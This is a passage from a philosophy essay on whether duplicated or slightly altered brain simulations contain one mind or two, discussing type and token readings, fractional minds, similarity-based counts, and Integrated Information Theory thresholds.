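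Rearranging a sum can change its result when a computer rounds at each step. Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the first two numbers first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the last number gives 100.4 again, which it also rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Exact arithmetic would give 100.8 in either order. In the simulation, the difference could determine whether a neuron fires.

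### Counting experiences instead of computations

Premise 3 can also be doubted because computationalism allows two different computations to give the same experience. Research on perception gives some reason to think this happens. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate small groups of neurons in the mouse cortex and looked for a minimum level of activity that a mouse can perceive. If there is one, some differences in neural activity are too small to notice.

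However, very small differences are sometimes noticeable. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) cites evidence that people can detect the stimulation of a single touch fibre, and that stimulating single neurons in rats affects their responses in detection tasks. These experiments measure what a subject can detect, which may not be quite what she experiences. They can't show that two brain states feel exactly alike when she can't tell them apart, but it would be surprising if every difference in a brain changed the experience.

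A type theorist can use this by counting types of experience, so that two machines share a subject whenever their whole experience at that time is the same. The theorist then doesn't have to decide whether A + B is the same computation as B + A, or whether an unread bit is part of the computation, because neither affects how the room looks to the simulated woman.

If two different computations can share a mind, the number of computations doesn't explain the number of minds. The type theorist then loses her simplest argument, that there is only one mind because there is only one computation. She could say instead that there is only one mind because there is only one experience, but a token theorist believes that there are two exactly similar experiences, so this restates the disagreement.

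Counting minds also becomes much harder. The type theorist needs a theory of which experience each computation produces, detailed enough to determine whether a lamp at brightness 200 looks different from one at brightness 201. Nobody has such a theory. Asking the two simulated women wouldn't help, because each sees only one lamp and they may well describe their lamps in the same words.

Perhaps the biggest problem with counting types of experience is that people with very different brains might share a subject. Two patients might wake from anaesthesia in different hospitals, each aware of nothing except a faint hum. They have different memories and speak different languages, but none of that is part of their experience yet. If the two hums are exactly alike, then on this view there is only one subject until one of the patients remembers her name. Counting types of computation could keep them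 apart, because their brains store different memories. Such sharing need not be rare, since the simpler an experience is, the more likely it seems that other brains are having it too.

Counting experiences doesn't remove the original objection either, since some small increase in the lamp's brightness will still change the woman's experience and so add a subject.

### How long a change stays easy to undo

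Premise 5 concerns trivial, reversible changes, and some changes remain easy to reverse for much longer than others. A program may correct a flipped bit by itself, for example by storing three copies of every bit and using the majority value. If somebody flips one copy, the program restores it to match the other two. The two machines' memories differed briefly, but their programs always used the same value.

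A difference can also last without spreading. If somebody flips L in the lamp machine, L stays wrong forever, but no other bit becomes wrong. Even after a million ticks, flipping L again would make the machine match the original.

In most nontrivial programs, other parts will read the altered value and become wrong too. If each wrong bit corrupted one new bit at every step, the number of wrong bits would double each time, and the errors would reach all eight billion bits of a one-gigabyte memory within 33 steps. Flipping the first bit back would then repair only one of the errors.

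Copying the unaltered machine's memory would still work if the technician paused both machines first. Without an unaltered machine, she could restore a snapshot of the memory from before the flip and rerun the program from there with the same inputs. If the machine were logically reversible and had kept enough information about its inputs, she could also run it backwards to the moment of the flip. All of these methods involve the state of the whole machine, so they are much less trivial than flipping a bit, though an engineer could make a single button carry them out.

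This slightly weakens the objection to the type reading. If we count types of experience, there is no second mind until the difference reaches the simulated brain and the lamp looks brighter. A technician who flips the bit back before then has not removed a mind. If she waits until after, undoing the change will generally require correcting a large part of the simulated brain as well. But the step that creates the mind is still trivial, and many people will find that objectionable enough.

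Brains are more like the program with spreading errors, although how far an error spreads is uncertain. For *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike (a single firing) in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in total among the neurons it connects to.

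They calculated that this amplification makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of any stimulus. This noise carries no information. They concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, which carries information in how often neurons fire rather than in the exact timing of each spike. If this is right, one extra spike may make no difference to what the brain is computing, even though it causes 28 more.

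In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons they observed were firing more, and fewer than 1% were firing less. Earlier estimates were that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons, but the light often triggered several spikes, so these results do not show what a single spike would do. The response was also brief. The researchers could identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others, but this became much harder soon after the stimulation ended.

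Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, stimulated single neurons in mice looking at images and found that excitatory neurons, on average, suppressed other neurons. So one spike need not soon set off the whole cortex, even though multiplying 28 by itself a few times might suggest it would. But suppressing activity can change what happens next just as increasing it can, so neither study shows that a brain returns to the course it would otherwise have taken.

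A researcher can run a simulation twice from exactly the same state and compare the runs directly. Izhikevich and Edelman built a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion connections, based partly on scans of a human brain. After a period of random input, they turned the input off and let the network continue without noise. They then ran it from the same state with and without one extra spike. On average, the overall electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation, and eventually the activity of every neuron was different. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference.

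They also tried a smaller change, giving one neuron a single extra input that was too weak to make it fire by itself. This change took longer to spread and often had no effect. Some perturbations to a brain-like system can therefore disappear without anyone correcting them.

Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret the sensitivity to single spikes. Individual spikes might be too volatile to matter, so that only the statistical pattern of firing is important, or every spike might matter because it helps determine what the brain does next. If somebody ran two copies of a conscious brain simulation and added a spike to one of them, a type theorist who thought every spike mattered would immediately count a new type of computation. A type theorist who thought only the statistical pattern mattered might still count the two as the same computation half a second later, even though every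 neuron would by then be firing at different times in the two copies.

Even if differences in individual spikes don't count, a second mind may still appear later. Two runs with similar statistics can lead to different thoughts and actions. If one simulated woman eventually decides to get up while the other stays in her chair, they are having different experiences by any reasonable standard. A change too small to matter when it happened would then have created a second mind later, when nobody was touching either machine.

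This also limits how often the type reading could apply to living brains. Two duplicates of a person would receive different random disturbances from the start, so if every spike counts, they would stop sharing a computation almost at once. If only firing rates count, they might share one for longer. The type reading is much more likely to apply to digital machines running in lockstep than to biological twins or duplicates.

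## Whether a second mind can appear by degrees

A type theorist who can't say exactly how much two computations must differ to count as two minds may prefer to deny that there is an exact threshold. On this view, two matching machines share one mind. As the second machine diverges from the first, there is slightly more than one mind, later one and a half, and eventually two. Brightening the lamp slightly then adds only a small fraction of a mind, and undoing the change removes that fraction.

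### Which machine adds the fraction

Suppose the operator has altered B slightly, and there are now 1.01 minds. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask which machine adds the extra 0.01. The operator changed B, which is a reason to say that B does, but somebody who arrived afterwards would just find two machines that differ slightly, and could equally well describe A as an altered version of B.

This objection is fairly weak by itself, because an amount can belong to two things jointly. Two round rugs that almost overlap entirely cover slightly more floor than one rug does, and neither rug in particular covers the extra. A type theorist can say the same about the total amount of experience. This is harder to say about a subject, because if there is an additional hundredth of a subject, we want to know what she sees and which machine makes her see it.

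Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's more serious objection is that it is unclear what a fraction of an experience would be, or how one unified subject could gradually split into two.

One possible answer is that two subjects can overlap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, treat a subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, meaning there is something it is like to have them all at once. They imagine two aliens whose brains share a tiny bit of tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they are plausibly two subjects. In a second case, the aliens share a million experiences and differ in only two, a green dot at the left edge of the visual field and a red dot at the right edge. Each dot is experienced together with everything except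 the other dot. This is plausibly one subject who is very slightly disunified. If the two brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second, and somewhere in the middle there is neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

If the type reading is true, the lamp example looks like the second case. The women share their experience of the room and differ only in how bright the lamp is. "By degrees" then has a fairly definite meaning: the shared part shrinks as B changes.

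But this requires a controversial view about unity, since most philosophers have assumed that if the green dot is unified with the sound of the motor, and the sound is unified with the red dot, then the two dots are unified with each other. The aliens also share tissue, so their shared experiences have a single physical basis, whereas A and B share only a pattern. A token theorist will say that A and B support two complete bundles that are almost exactly alike.

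### Copying part of an experience

Bostrom also argues that minds can appear by degrees, but he starts from the token reading. He asks how one run of a program becomes two runs that are identical throughout. In his copper wire example, the second mind appears when the insulating sheet goes in. He then considers adding the insulation gradually, and finds that the result depends on how it is done.

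One way to duplicate a computation gradually is to insulate its components completely, a few at a time. At first, an engineer only doubles each logic gate, and the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. A single gate is far too simple to produce an experience, so doubling it does not double any experience. The engineer then lengthens the separated stretches, so that signals pass through two gates before merging, and later through whole regions of the computer. Eventually a stretch is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to support an experience. By Bostrom's test, the experience now exists twice if that stretch would have produced it on its own.

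At some stage, the simulated woman's hearing might exist twice while her sight still exists once. The change is gradual, but each fragment of experience is either fully copied or not copied at all, so it involves no puzzling fractions. Bostrom thinks this kind of partial duplication is not especially problematic. It also makes the exploit less alarming, because insulating one particular gate may still add the first extra fragment of experience, but it doesn't add a rich mind.

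A type theorist might try to treat the altered machine the same way, saying that B adds only a fragment, the experience of the brighter lamp. This probably fails Bostrom's test, because the part of B that registers brightness would be unlikely to have any experience if it ran alone. Seeing a lamp presumably requires much of the rest of the brain. If we include enough of the brain to support the experience, the fragment again contains most of the woman, so B adds much more than the experience of a brighter lamp.

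### Insulation that leaks

Alternatively, the engineer could put a very thin sheet through the entire computer at once and slowly thicken it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as many random devices between the two halves. At any time, each device lets a signal across with probability *P*. There is effectively no insulation if *P* is 1 and perfect insulation if *P* is 0.

If every device settles into one state before the program starts and stays there, only some parts of the computer are insulated, so this is the same as the previous case. If the devices keep changing and *P* is large, connections keep opening between the halves, so the halves can't work independently and there is only one mind.

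Even if the devices keep changing, every one of them could by chance block every time, which would keep the halves separate for the whole run. If *P* is 0.5 and there are only 1,000 occasions, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. It would still happen eventually if somebody ran the program often enough.

Bostrom suggests that a system must be reasonably reliable to run a program, since otherwise it would match the program only by chance. But reliability comes in degrees, so whether the halves are running the program separately should come in degrees too. In this case the whole experience exists twice to some extent, rather than only part of it existing twice. He wonders whether we should say that there are 1.78 experiences, or that it is indeterminate whether there are one or two.

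### A mind made of unreliable gates

The same puzzle arises for a single computer, so a type theorist faces it as well. Bostrom describes an inherently unreliable AND gate that gives the correct output with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs. We can imagine a computer in which all the gates, memory cells and wires are unreliable in this way.

Such a computer will nearly always go wrong. The probability that 1,000 steps in a row all go right is

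0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. A simulation of a brain would need vastly more steps, so nobody should expect to see one succeed. But it could succeed by luck, and the computer would then go through exactly the same states as a perfect one.

Bostrom asks us to imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, all of which happen to make no errors during the run. The first has perfect gates and certainly runs the program. The next few must run it too, because the components of real computers are also imperfect. In the last computer, the gates' outputs don't depend on their inputs, so it runs no program. The experience must therefore disappear somewhere in between. It can't disappear piece by piece, because all the gates in a given computer are equally unreliable, so every part of the experience is equally well supported. Bostrom also does not believe that it all disappears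 at one exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience falls while its character stays the same. One of these computers might have 0.85 of a mind, which would see the same bright red as a whole mind, whereas the colours dim in Chalmers's discussion of fading qualia.

The argument assumes that the gates' dispositions matter. In a lucky run, every gate does what a perfect gate would do. Someone who agrees with Maudlin that experience depends only on present activity should say that every lucky run produces a whole mind, even if the gates' outputs are random.

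The source of the unreliability also matters. Bostrom considers a second kind of gate, with a perfectly reliable core that a separate chance device sometimes disables. If no core is disabled during a run, the program runs normally and there is a whole mind. If some cores are disabled but the chance devices happen to give the right outputs, he thinks the program has not really run. Fractions arise only for the first kind of gate, whose unreliability is built in.

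Yet the two kinds of gate can behave identically. Suppose a chance device disables the core 2% of the time and then outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The gate gives the right output with probability 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, the same as Bostrom's other gate. In a lucky run of 1,000 steps, about ten of the right outputs will typically be accidents, and only about one lucky run in 26,000 will have none. So two computers could go through the same states, with the same chance of error at every step, and only one would have a fractional mind, because the other would nearly always fail to run the program. A theorist who thinks dispositions matter can accept this, but it is surprising that the amount of experience should depend on whether the randomness is inside the gate or next to it.

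Bostrom says that the amount varies smoothly with the reliability of the components, but he doesn't give a formula. If a gate is right with probability *p*, one possible formula is 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for one that only guesses. The computer in the example would then have 0.98 of a mind, and 0.85 of a mind would require gates that are right 92.5% of the time. Another possible formula multiplies the amount by 0.98 at every step, which leaves less than two billionths of a mind after 1,000 steps. The second formula seems wrong, because a mind would shrink just by continuing to exist. Many other formulas would work as well as the first, such as its square, which gives 0.96 for the same computer.

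Schwitzgebel and Nelson are sympathetic to fractional subjects, but they admit that it is not obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They illustrate this with global workspace theory. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 gives no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 gives exactly one subject. A workspace of size 1,500 would then give half a subject if the relation is linear, but nearly 0.6 of a subject if it is logarithmic.

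One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer is running the program. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish this indeterminacy from a fractional number of subjects, since exactly 0.3589 subjects would still be a determinate number. They defend only the broader claim that the number of subjects need not always be a determinate whole number, and they find that other philosophers are usually more willing to accept indeterminacy than fractions.

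Bostrom replies that we could then treat fractional numbers as a refinement of our concept of a mind, which was too imprecise for such cases. That may be a sensible way to talk, but we would be choosing the refinement, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence that a verbal convention can't determine whether copying a suffering brain adds pain.

### Less pain that feels the same

According to Bostrom, if a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units but feels just the same, there is less of it in exactly the sense that there is less pain when one subject has a certain pain than when two subjects do.

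A woman in pain would notice nothing if her exact duplicate in another building stopped feeling pain, even though on the token reading the total amount of pain would halve. So although she wouldn't notice her own pain falling to 0.3, that doesn't prove the fall is unreal.

But when the duplicate's pain stops, someone no longer suffers, whereas a woman whose quantity of pain falls from 1 to 0.3 still suffers, and the pain feels exactly as bad to her. Bostrom suggests that subjects might also be fractional, in which case seven-tenths of a subject would have stopped suffering. This makes his view consistent, but anyone puzzled by three-tenths of a pain will find three-tenths of a subject just as puzzling.

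He also says that a continuous amount of experience is formally no more mysterious than the length of a stick. That seems right, but sticks can also be counted. Ten sticks of 30 centimetres have the same total length as three sticks of a metre. Likewise, ten computers with 0.3 of a mind each have the same quantity of experience as three ordinary ones. But with the ten computers, ten women seem to be looking at lamps, and with the three ordinary ones, only three.

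Ordinary examples of gradual changes in consciousness don't show that an unchanged experience can exist in a smaller amount. People drift into dreamless sleep, and infants presumably become conscious gradually, but as Bostrom points out, the experience itself changes in these cases, for instance by becoming more fragmented.

### Counting by the amount of material

A smaller amount of experience might instead mean a smaller chance that the experience is yours. Paul Almond, an independent writer, describes such a view in the comments on the LessWrong post *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009). He calls the quantity "measure" and says that it matters statistically but makes no subjective difference. On his view, if you could exist in either of two ways, and one has a thousand times the measure of the other, you should think it more likely that you exist in the way with more measure.

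Almond imagines a billion computers simulating you just before you open a box and see a red ball, and one computer simulating you just before you see a blue ball. He thinks you should expect red. Someone who ignores copies says the chances are equal, because there are only two different simulations. Almond replies that the billion computers are never exactly alike. A switch might be at 11.964 volts in one and 11.985 volts in another, although both voltages stand for the same digit. If that were enough to make the programs different, someone who ignores copies would have to lower the chance of blue from a half to about one in a billion. This is the type theorist's problem of how closely to compare computations, applied to what you should expect to see.

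The simplest way to measure experience in the water computer is by the amount of water. A comment on *On building Omelas for shrimp* attributes a solution of this type to Almond. If the whole computer has one unit of experience, each half has half a unit after the cut, and each of eight slices has an eighth. Writing labels on the slices moves hardly any water, so the total stays at one unit. Neither the button nor the labels can therefore increase the amount of experience. This measure also fits the intuition, mentioned by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, that the total volume of experience should be connected to the volume of material.

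This view has some strange consequences. Pouring away half the water without cutting anything would halve the experience, even though every gate would still work as before. Doubling the thickness of an electronic computer's wires would double its experience. Computationalists say that the kind of material makes no difference to a mind, so it would be odd if the quantity mattered so much. They would also have to choose a measure of quantity, such as mass, volume or energy. If they chose mass, a gigantic water computer simulating a brain would have enormously more experience than the brain. If the two halves of the water computer ended up simulating strangers, the total amount of experience would still be 1.

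In the comments, Almond defines a mind's measure by how easy the mind is to find. It has more measure if a larger share of all the possible algorithms for finding something like it would succeed. This is not simply the amount of material, although he does say that more redundancy in a computer makes it more likely to be the one causing your experiences. He describes a simulated mind that gradually encrypts itself, becoming slightly harder to detect at each step. He argues that it would not stop existing at any particular step, so its measure must fall instead. It is less clear that cutting a computer in half would leave this kind of measure exactly the same.

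One reader of steven0461's post asked who is supposed to find the mind. Another objected that if the algorithm for finding a mind is longer than the program it finds, the algorithm is supplying the program itself. Almond answered that nothing important happens when a search algorithm grows from 10²¹ bits to 10²¹ + 1. He accepts that every interpretation of an object picks out something real. Walls and milometers would then have minds, though with very little measure. This view avoids a cut-off, but it accepts a result that the usual conditions on implementation were meant to rule out.

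A commenter on *On building Omelas for shrimp* was once quite sympathetic to weighting minds by their material, but now suspects this approach imposes too much precision on something vague.

### Counting by similarity

A type theorist is more likely to want a count based on how much the computations differ. *On building Omelas for shrimp* proposes something like this for the ethics of killing simulations, comparing each simulation with the most similar one running at the time. This can't be used directly to count minds, because two identical simulations would each count as zero, and so would the pair.

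A formula for measuring diversity does better, and can serve as an illustration. Two nearly identical species add less variety to a forest than two very different ones, so an ecologist may want to count them as fewer than two. Suppose there are *n* equally common species, and every pair has a similarity *z*, where 0 means that they have nothing in common and 1 means that they are identical. They count as

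*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*z*).

If we apply this to computers instead of species, two computers count as follows:

| Similarity *z* | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2 |

The trivial change no longer creates a whole mind. If similarity is the share of bits that match, flipping one bit in a one-gigabyte memory adds about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of a mind. The operator also gains very little by making many slightly different slices. Eight slices with a similarity of 0.999 to one another count as 1.0009 minds, and no number of them can count as more than 1/*z*, which is about 1.001. The formula also resolves the question about symmetry, because it treats A and B alike, with each contributing half of the 1.0005.

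This count also deals well with overlapping minds. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* supposes that the population of China forms one collective mind, and asks whether everyone except one person whose contribution is not essential forms another mind with its own ethical weight. If so, there could be an enormous number of such minds, each leaving out a different person. If we count by similarity, these minds would add almost nothing to the first. The 255 groups of identical slices that Pruss's argument seems to produce would count as one.

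Under the limit of 1/*z*, all eight billion people would count as fewer than two minds if any two of them had a similarity of 0.5. They would count as at least four billion only if that similarity were about one in eight billion or less. So a type theorist needs a scale on which the two women looking at lamps are almost identical, but any two ordinary people have a similarity of almost zero.

The fraction of bits that match does not work as this scale. Two unrelated strings of random bits match in about half their places, so two strangers would count as 1.33 minds. One could adjust for that, but differences in bits the program never reads would still lower the similarity without changing what anyone sees. Comparing experiences directly would again require a theory of which experience each computation produces.

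The formula also makes the amount of experience in one machine depend on the other machines. While both women exist, each machine contributes just over half a mind. Switching off the second machine would raise the first machine's contribution to 1, even if the machines were in different galaxies. Bostrom objected to the type reading for very similar reasons, and making the count continuous doesn't remove the dependence.

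### Amounts and points of view

The three counts give different answers for the water computer. In the table, the uncut computer has one unit of material, and "two full-size computers" means someone has built a second one.

| Situation | Bostrom's quantity | Amount of material | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uncut computer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical halves | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two halves with similarity 0.999 | 2 | 1 | 1.0005 |
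| Two halves simulating strangers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two full-size identical computers | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only the similarity count is a version of the gradual option. Bostrom's quantity changes when somebody inserts the sheet, and it can rise smoothly from 1 to 2 if the insulation improves smoothly. But it does not change when one half starts to differ from the other, so a type theorist can't use his fractions to explain what happens to the women when the lamp gets brighter. The amount of material stays the same in both cases, which is why using it as the measure prevents both exploits.

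None of these quantities obviously measures how many points of view there are. The difficulty is clearest with Bostrom's unreliable computers. He holds that a fractional experience has the same character as a whole one, so even a computer with a thousandth of a mind supports a complete view of the room. As the gates become more reliable, the quantity rises smoothly from zero, but the number of views of the room seems to go straight from none to one. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his proposal is compatible with a sharp line between systems that have experience and systems that don't. If there is such a line, the number of views still jumps even though the quantity changes smoothly.

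Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider a similar objection, that half of something is already something. They imagine trying to make a man half conscious by removing his experiences as he drinks tea and remembers his childhood. However faint his last memory becomes, he still seems to be fully a subject until it disappears. They reply that the objector is asking for something contradictory. A being between zero subjects and one has no single, determinate experience, so we can't imagine what its experience is like.

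This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't help Bostrom much. His 0.85 of a mind has a determinate experience, exactly the one a whole mind would have, and we can easily imagine it. But we can't see why it isn't simply one mind. The reply fits the lamp example no better, because neither woman's experience is faint or indeterminate.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that a number is usually the best description of a system with more than one subject. They imagine an AI system consisting of an orbiting computer and 200 robots on a planet. If the parts are closely connected in the right way, there is plausibly one subject. If they are only loosely connected, there may be 201. Calling an intermediate case "101 subjects" would suggest a crowd of 101 ordinary people, which it does not resemble. A map of the connections might describe it better, just as describing the shape of a complicated bank of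 clouds is more informative than giving a number.

Saying that A and B amount to "one and a half minds" could mean that there is one whole subject and half of another, two subjects who are each three-quarters of a mind, or two subjects who share half of their experiences. The similarity formula gives the same figure for all three because it measures variety. Two nearly identical paintings are still two paintings, even though there is very little variety between them.

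If the operator makes the lamp in B just noticeably brighter, the type theorist may be right that this adds only 0.0005 to the amount of experience in the world. But there are now two views of the lamp, and on her theory there was only one before the change.

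## Thresholds and sudden jumps

If fractions of a mind make little sense, a type theorist can return to whole numbers and say that small differences between the machines don't matter. On this view, there is one mind while the machines are nearly alike and two once they differ enough, so a slightly brighter lamp doesn't add a mind.

Suppose a second mind appears when the two memories differ in a million bits. The technician can change 999,999 bits in the second machine without adding a mind, and then add one by flipping one more bit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that the exploit still exists at the threshold. The technician can make a mind appear and disappear by flipping that last bit back and forth. This conflicts with premise 5, that a trivial, reversible step should not create a rich mind.

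The type theorist might say that all the changes created the second mind together, just as the last straw breaks a camel's back only because of the other straws. That seems fair as an account of what caused the mind. But the technician can leave the first 999,999 changes in place permanently, and then a single bit determines whether there is one mind or two.

### Why some small step must matter

The sorites paradox helps explain why moving the threshold achieves so little. A million grains of sand make a heap. Removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. If we apply this rule 999,999 times, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

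The same reasoning applies to the two machines, which share a mind when their memories match. If flipping one more bit never stops two machines from sharing a mind, they share one however many bits the technician flips. Eight billion flips are enough to turn a one-gigabyte simulation of the woman into any other simulation that fits in the memory, so she would share a mind with everybody a machine of that size could simulate. A type theorist who rejects this conclusion must accept that a single flip can stop two machines from sharing a mind, unless it can be indeterminate how many minds there are.

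Like judging programs by whether they seem the same, a fixed threshold gives inconsistent answers for three machines. If the threshold is a million bits, and the second machine differs from the first by 600,000 bits and the third from the second by another 600,000, then the threshold separates the first machine from the third but neither of them from the second.

Fixed boundaries always give a consistent count. We could divide the lamp's 256 brightness levels into sixteen bands, from 0–15 up to 240–255, and say that two otherwise identical machines share a mind if their lamps are in the same band. But machines at levels 15 and 16 then have two minds, while machines at levels 0 and 15 have one, although their lamps differ fifteen times as much. Moving the boundaries only changes which one-level differences produce a second mind.

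A type theorist who uses experience to set the boundaries, counting two lamps as the same if nobody can see a difference, faces a difficulty that Chalmers (1995) mentions in passing in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. There may be nine intermediate shades between a dark red and a slightly darker red, with no visible difference between any two neighbours. Suppose likewise that people can't distinguish lamps one level apart but can distinguish lamps two levels apart. Level 200 then looks the same as 201, and 201 the same as 202, but 200 looks different from 202. If looking the same meant being the same type of experience, 200 and 202 would be both the same type and different types.

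One possible repair is to say that two machines share a mind if a chain of machines connects them and each machine's lamp looks the same as the next one's. Machines at levels 200 and 202 then have two minds between them if no other machines are running. Switching on a third machine at level 201 completes the chain and reduces the number of minds to one. It would be very odd if running another simulation of a conscious woman removed a mind.

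A better repair is to count two levels as giving the same type of experience only if every level that looks the same as one also looks the same as the other. Level 202 looks the same as 201 but not as 200, so levels 200 and 201 belong to different types. This definition is consistent, but it means that every one-level increase in brightness produces a new type of experience, even though nobody could see the difference by comparing the two lamps. The smallest change that adds a subject is then too small for anyone to notice.

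### A theory with a sharp line

Integrated Information Theory also has a sharp line, but it depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another, not on how alike two systems are. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, explain that Φ measures how much a system's causal structure would change if the system were divided where that would make the least difference. A system with a Φ of zero is nothing more than its parts and has no experience of its own. Overlapping groups of parts may each have some Φ, but under the theory's exclusion rule, only the group with the highest Φ can be conscious.

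Tononi and Koch give two reasons for the rule. Each experience has definite contents, so there isn't also a second experience with slightly less in it. And if overlapping groups were all conscious, we would be counting the causal effects of their shared parts more than once. The rule appeals to anyone who wants to count minds because it excludes overlapping ones. For example, an uncut computer can't have one mind in all of its water and another in the front half.

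The disadvantage is that a tiny change can determine which group has the highest Φ. Tononi and Koch apply this to the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes this bundle as primarily responsible for integrating the hemispheres. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres gradually became less effective, a minimal change in the traffic between the hemispheres would at some moment split one experience into two separate minds, which they acknowledge is counterintuitive.

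To see how this could happen, suppose each hemisphere has a Φ of 10 by itself and the whole brain has a Φ of 20 when the callosum works fully. Suppose also that the whole brain's Φ falls in proportion as the callosum weakens. A real calculation would be far more complicated, and Tononi and Koch admit that nobody can work out precise values for a realistic system.

| Strength of the callosum | Φ of each hemisphere | Φ of the whole brain | Minds | Total Φ of the minds |
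|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 60% | 10 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 51% | 10 | 10.2 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 49% | 10 | 9.8 | 2 | 20 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

With the connection at 51%, the whole brain has a higher Φ than either hemisphere, so there is one mind. At 49%, each hemisphere has a higher Φ than the whole, so there are two. We could make the step between these percentages as small as we liked. With these numbers, the total amount of consciousness also nearly doubles as the connection gets slightly worse.

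The table, read from the bottom up, describes a surgeon gradually joining two brains. The brains exchange more and more signals but still have two minds, until one slight improvement in the link replaces both with a single mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that lines this sharp are implausible, because they would let tiny differences in structure make arbitrarily large differences in the number of minds. In their example of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, strengthening the links very slightly could reduce the number of minds from 201 to one.

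None of this gives the type theorist the threshold she wants. The two machines in the lamp example do not affect each other, so under a rule about connections, they could never share a mind, however alike they were. But the theory does show that some scientists are prepared to reject premise 5 and accept that a minimal change can create a mind, if the rest of the theory is convincing enough.

At 49%, the hemisphere that controls speech receives almost the same signals as at 51%. The patient would presumably keep describing the room in the same words, even though, according to the theory, the mind that saw the whole room no longer exists.

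### Replacing a single neuron

Chalmers has a well-known objection to sudden changes of this kind. He supposes, to refute the idea, that a silicon copy of his brain with exactly the same organization would have no experience. He then imagines someone replacing his neurons with chips one at a time while he watches a basketball game. If his experience didn't fade gradually, replacing one particular neuron would end a whole field of experience. Switching between that neuron and its chip could then make the experience blink on and off.

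Chalmers finds it implausible, if not bizarre, that experience would suddenly disappear as neurons are replaced. It would be arbitrary for this to happen when exactly half or a quarter of the neurons remained. If someone replaced the crucial neuron bit by bit, exchanging a few molecules would be enough to end experience. The laws connecting brains to experience would also have an abrupt break, unlike any other fundamental laws we know.

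He uses this argument to defend the view that organization is what matters, whether the parts are neurons, chips or water pipes. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote his complaint about abrupt breaks for the opposite purpose, to explain why some theorists may dislike what computationalism implies about slicing. The argument may not apply equally well to both cases.

To rule out gradual fading, Chalmers uses the argument that Bishop adapted for his robot. If experience faded gradually, an intermediate person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink while sincerely judging it to be bright red, and a rational person is very unlikely to be so mistaken. Chalmers therefore concludes that experience neither fades nor suddenly disappears, and that the silicon copy is conscious too.

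In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure. Together, these assumptions suggest an alternative to the case of Joe, who has faint experiences and mistakes them for vivid ones. If the activity supports experience only as a whole, replacing some of it need not turn red into pink. It might instead become unclear whether there is any experience at all, and then nobody would definitely be making Joe's mistake. Mogensen also notes that Chalmers's conclusion would hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organization that consciousness requires.

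Chalmers insists that his argument is not a sorites. A sorites argument ignores the cases in between, whereas he considers them and rejects them because Joe would be badly mistaken. That reason doesn't carry over to the number of minds. If gradually altering the second machine increased the number of minds from one to two, neither woman would be wrong about anything along the way, because each would describe only her own room. An opponent of fractional minds therefore needs a different objection, such as that it is hard to say what a fraction of a subject would be.

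### Whether a jump in number is a jump in anything else

The objection to abrupt breaks is also weaker when applied to counts, because a whole number can't change without jumping. The equation *x*² = *c* has one solution, 0, when *c* is 0, and two solutions, 0.01 and −0.01, when *c* is 0.0001. The number of solutions doubles as soon as *c* rises above zero, but the two solutions move apart smoothly from 0 as *c* increases.

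Schwitzgebel and Nelson give a similar example with sets. Someone writes down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, then erases the 1 from the first and the 4 from the second. Both lists now name the same set, so there is one set instead of two. This sudden change doesn't puzzle us, because abstract objects can be distinct even when they differ only slightly.

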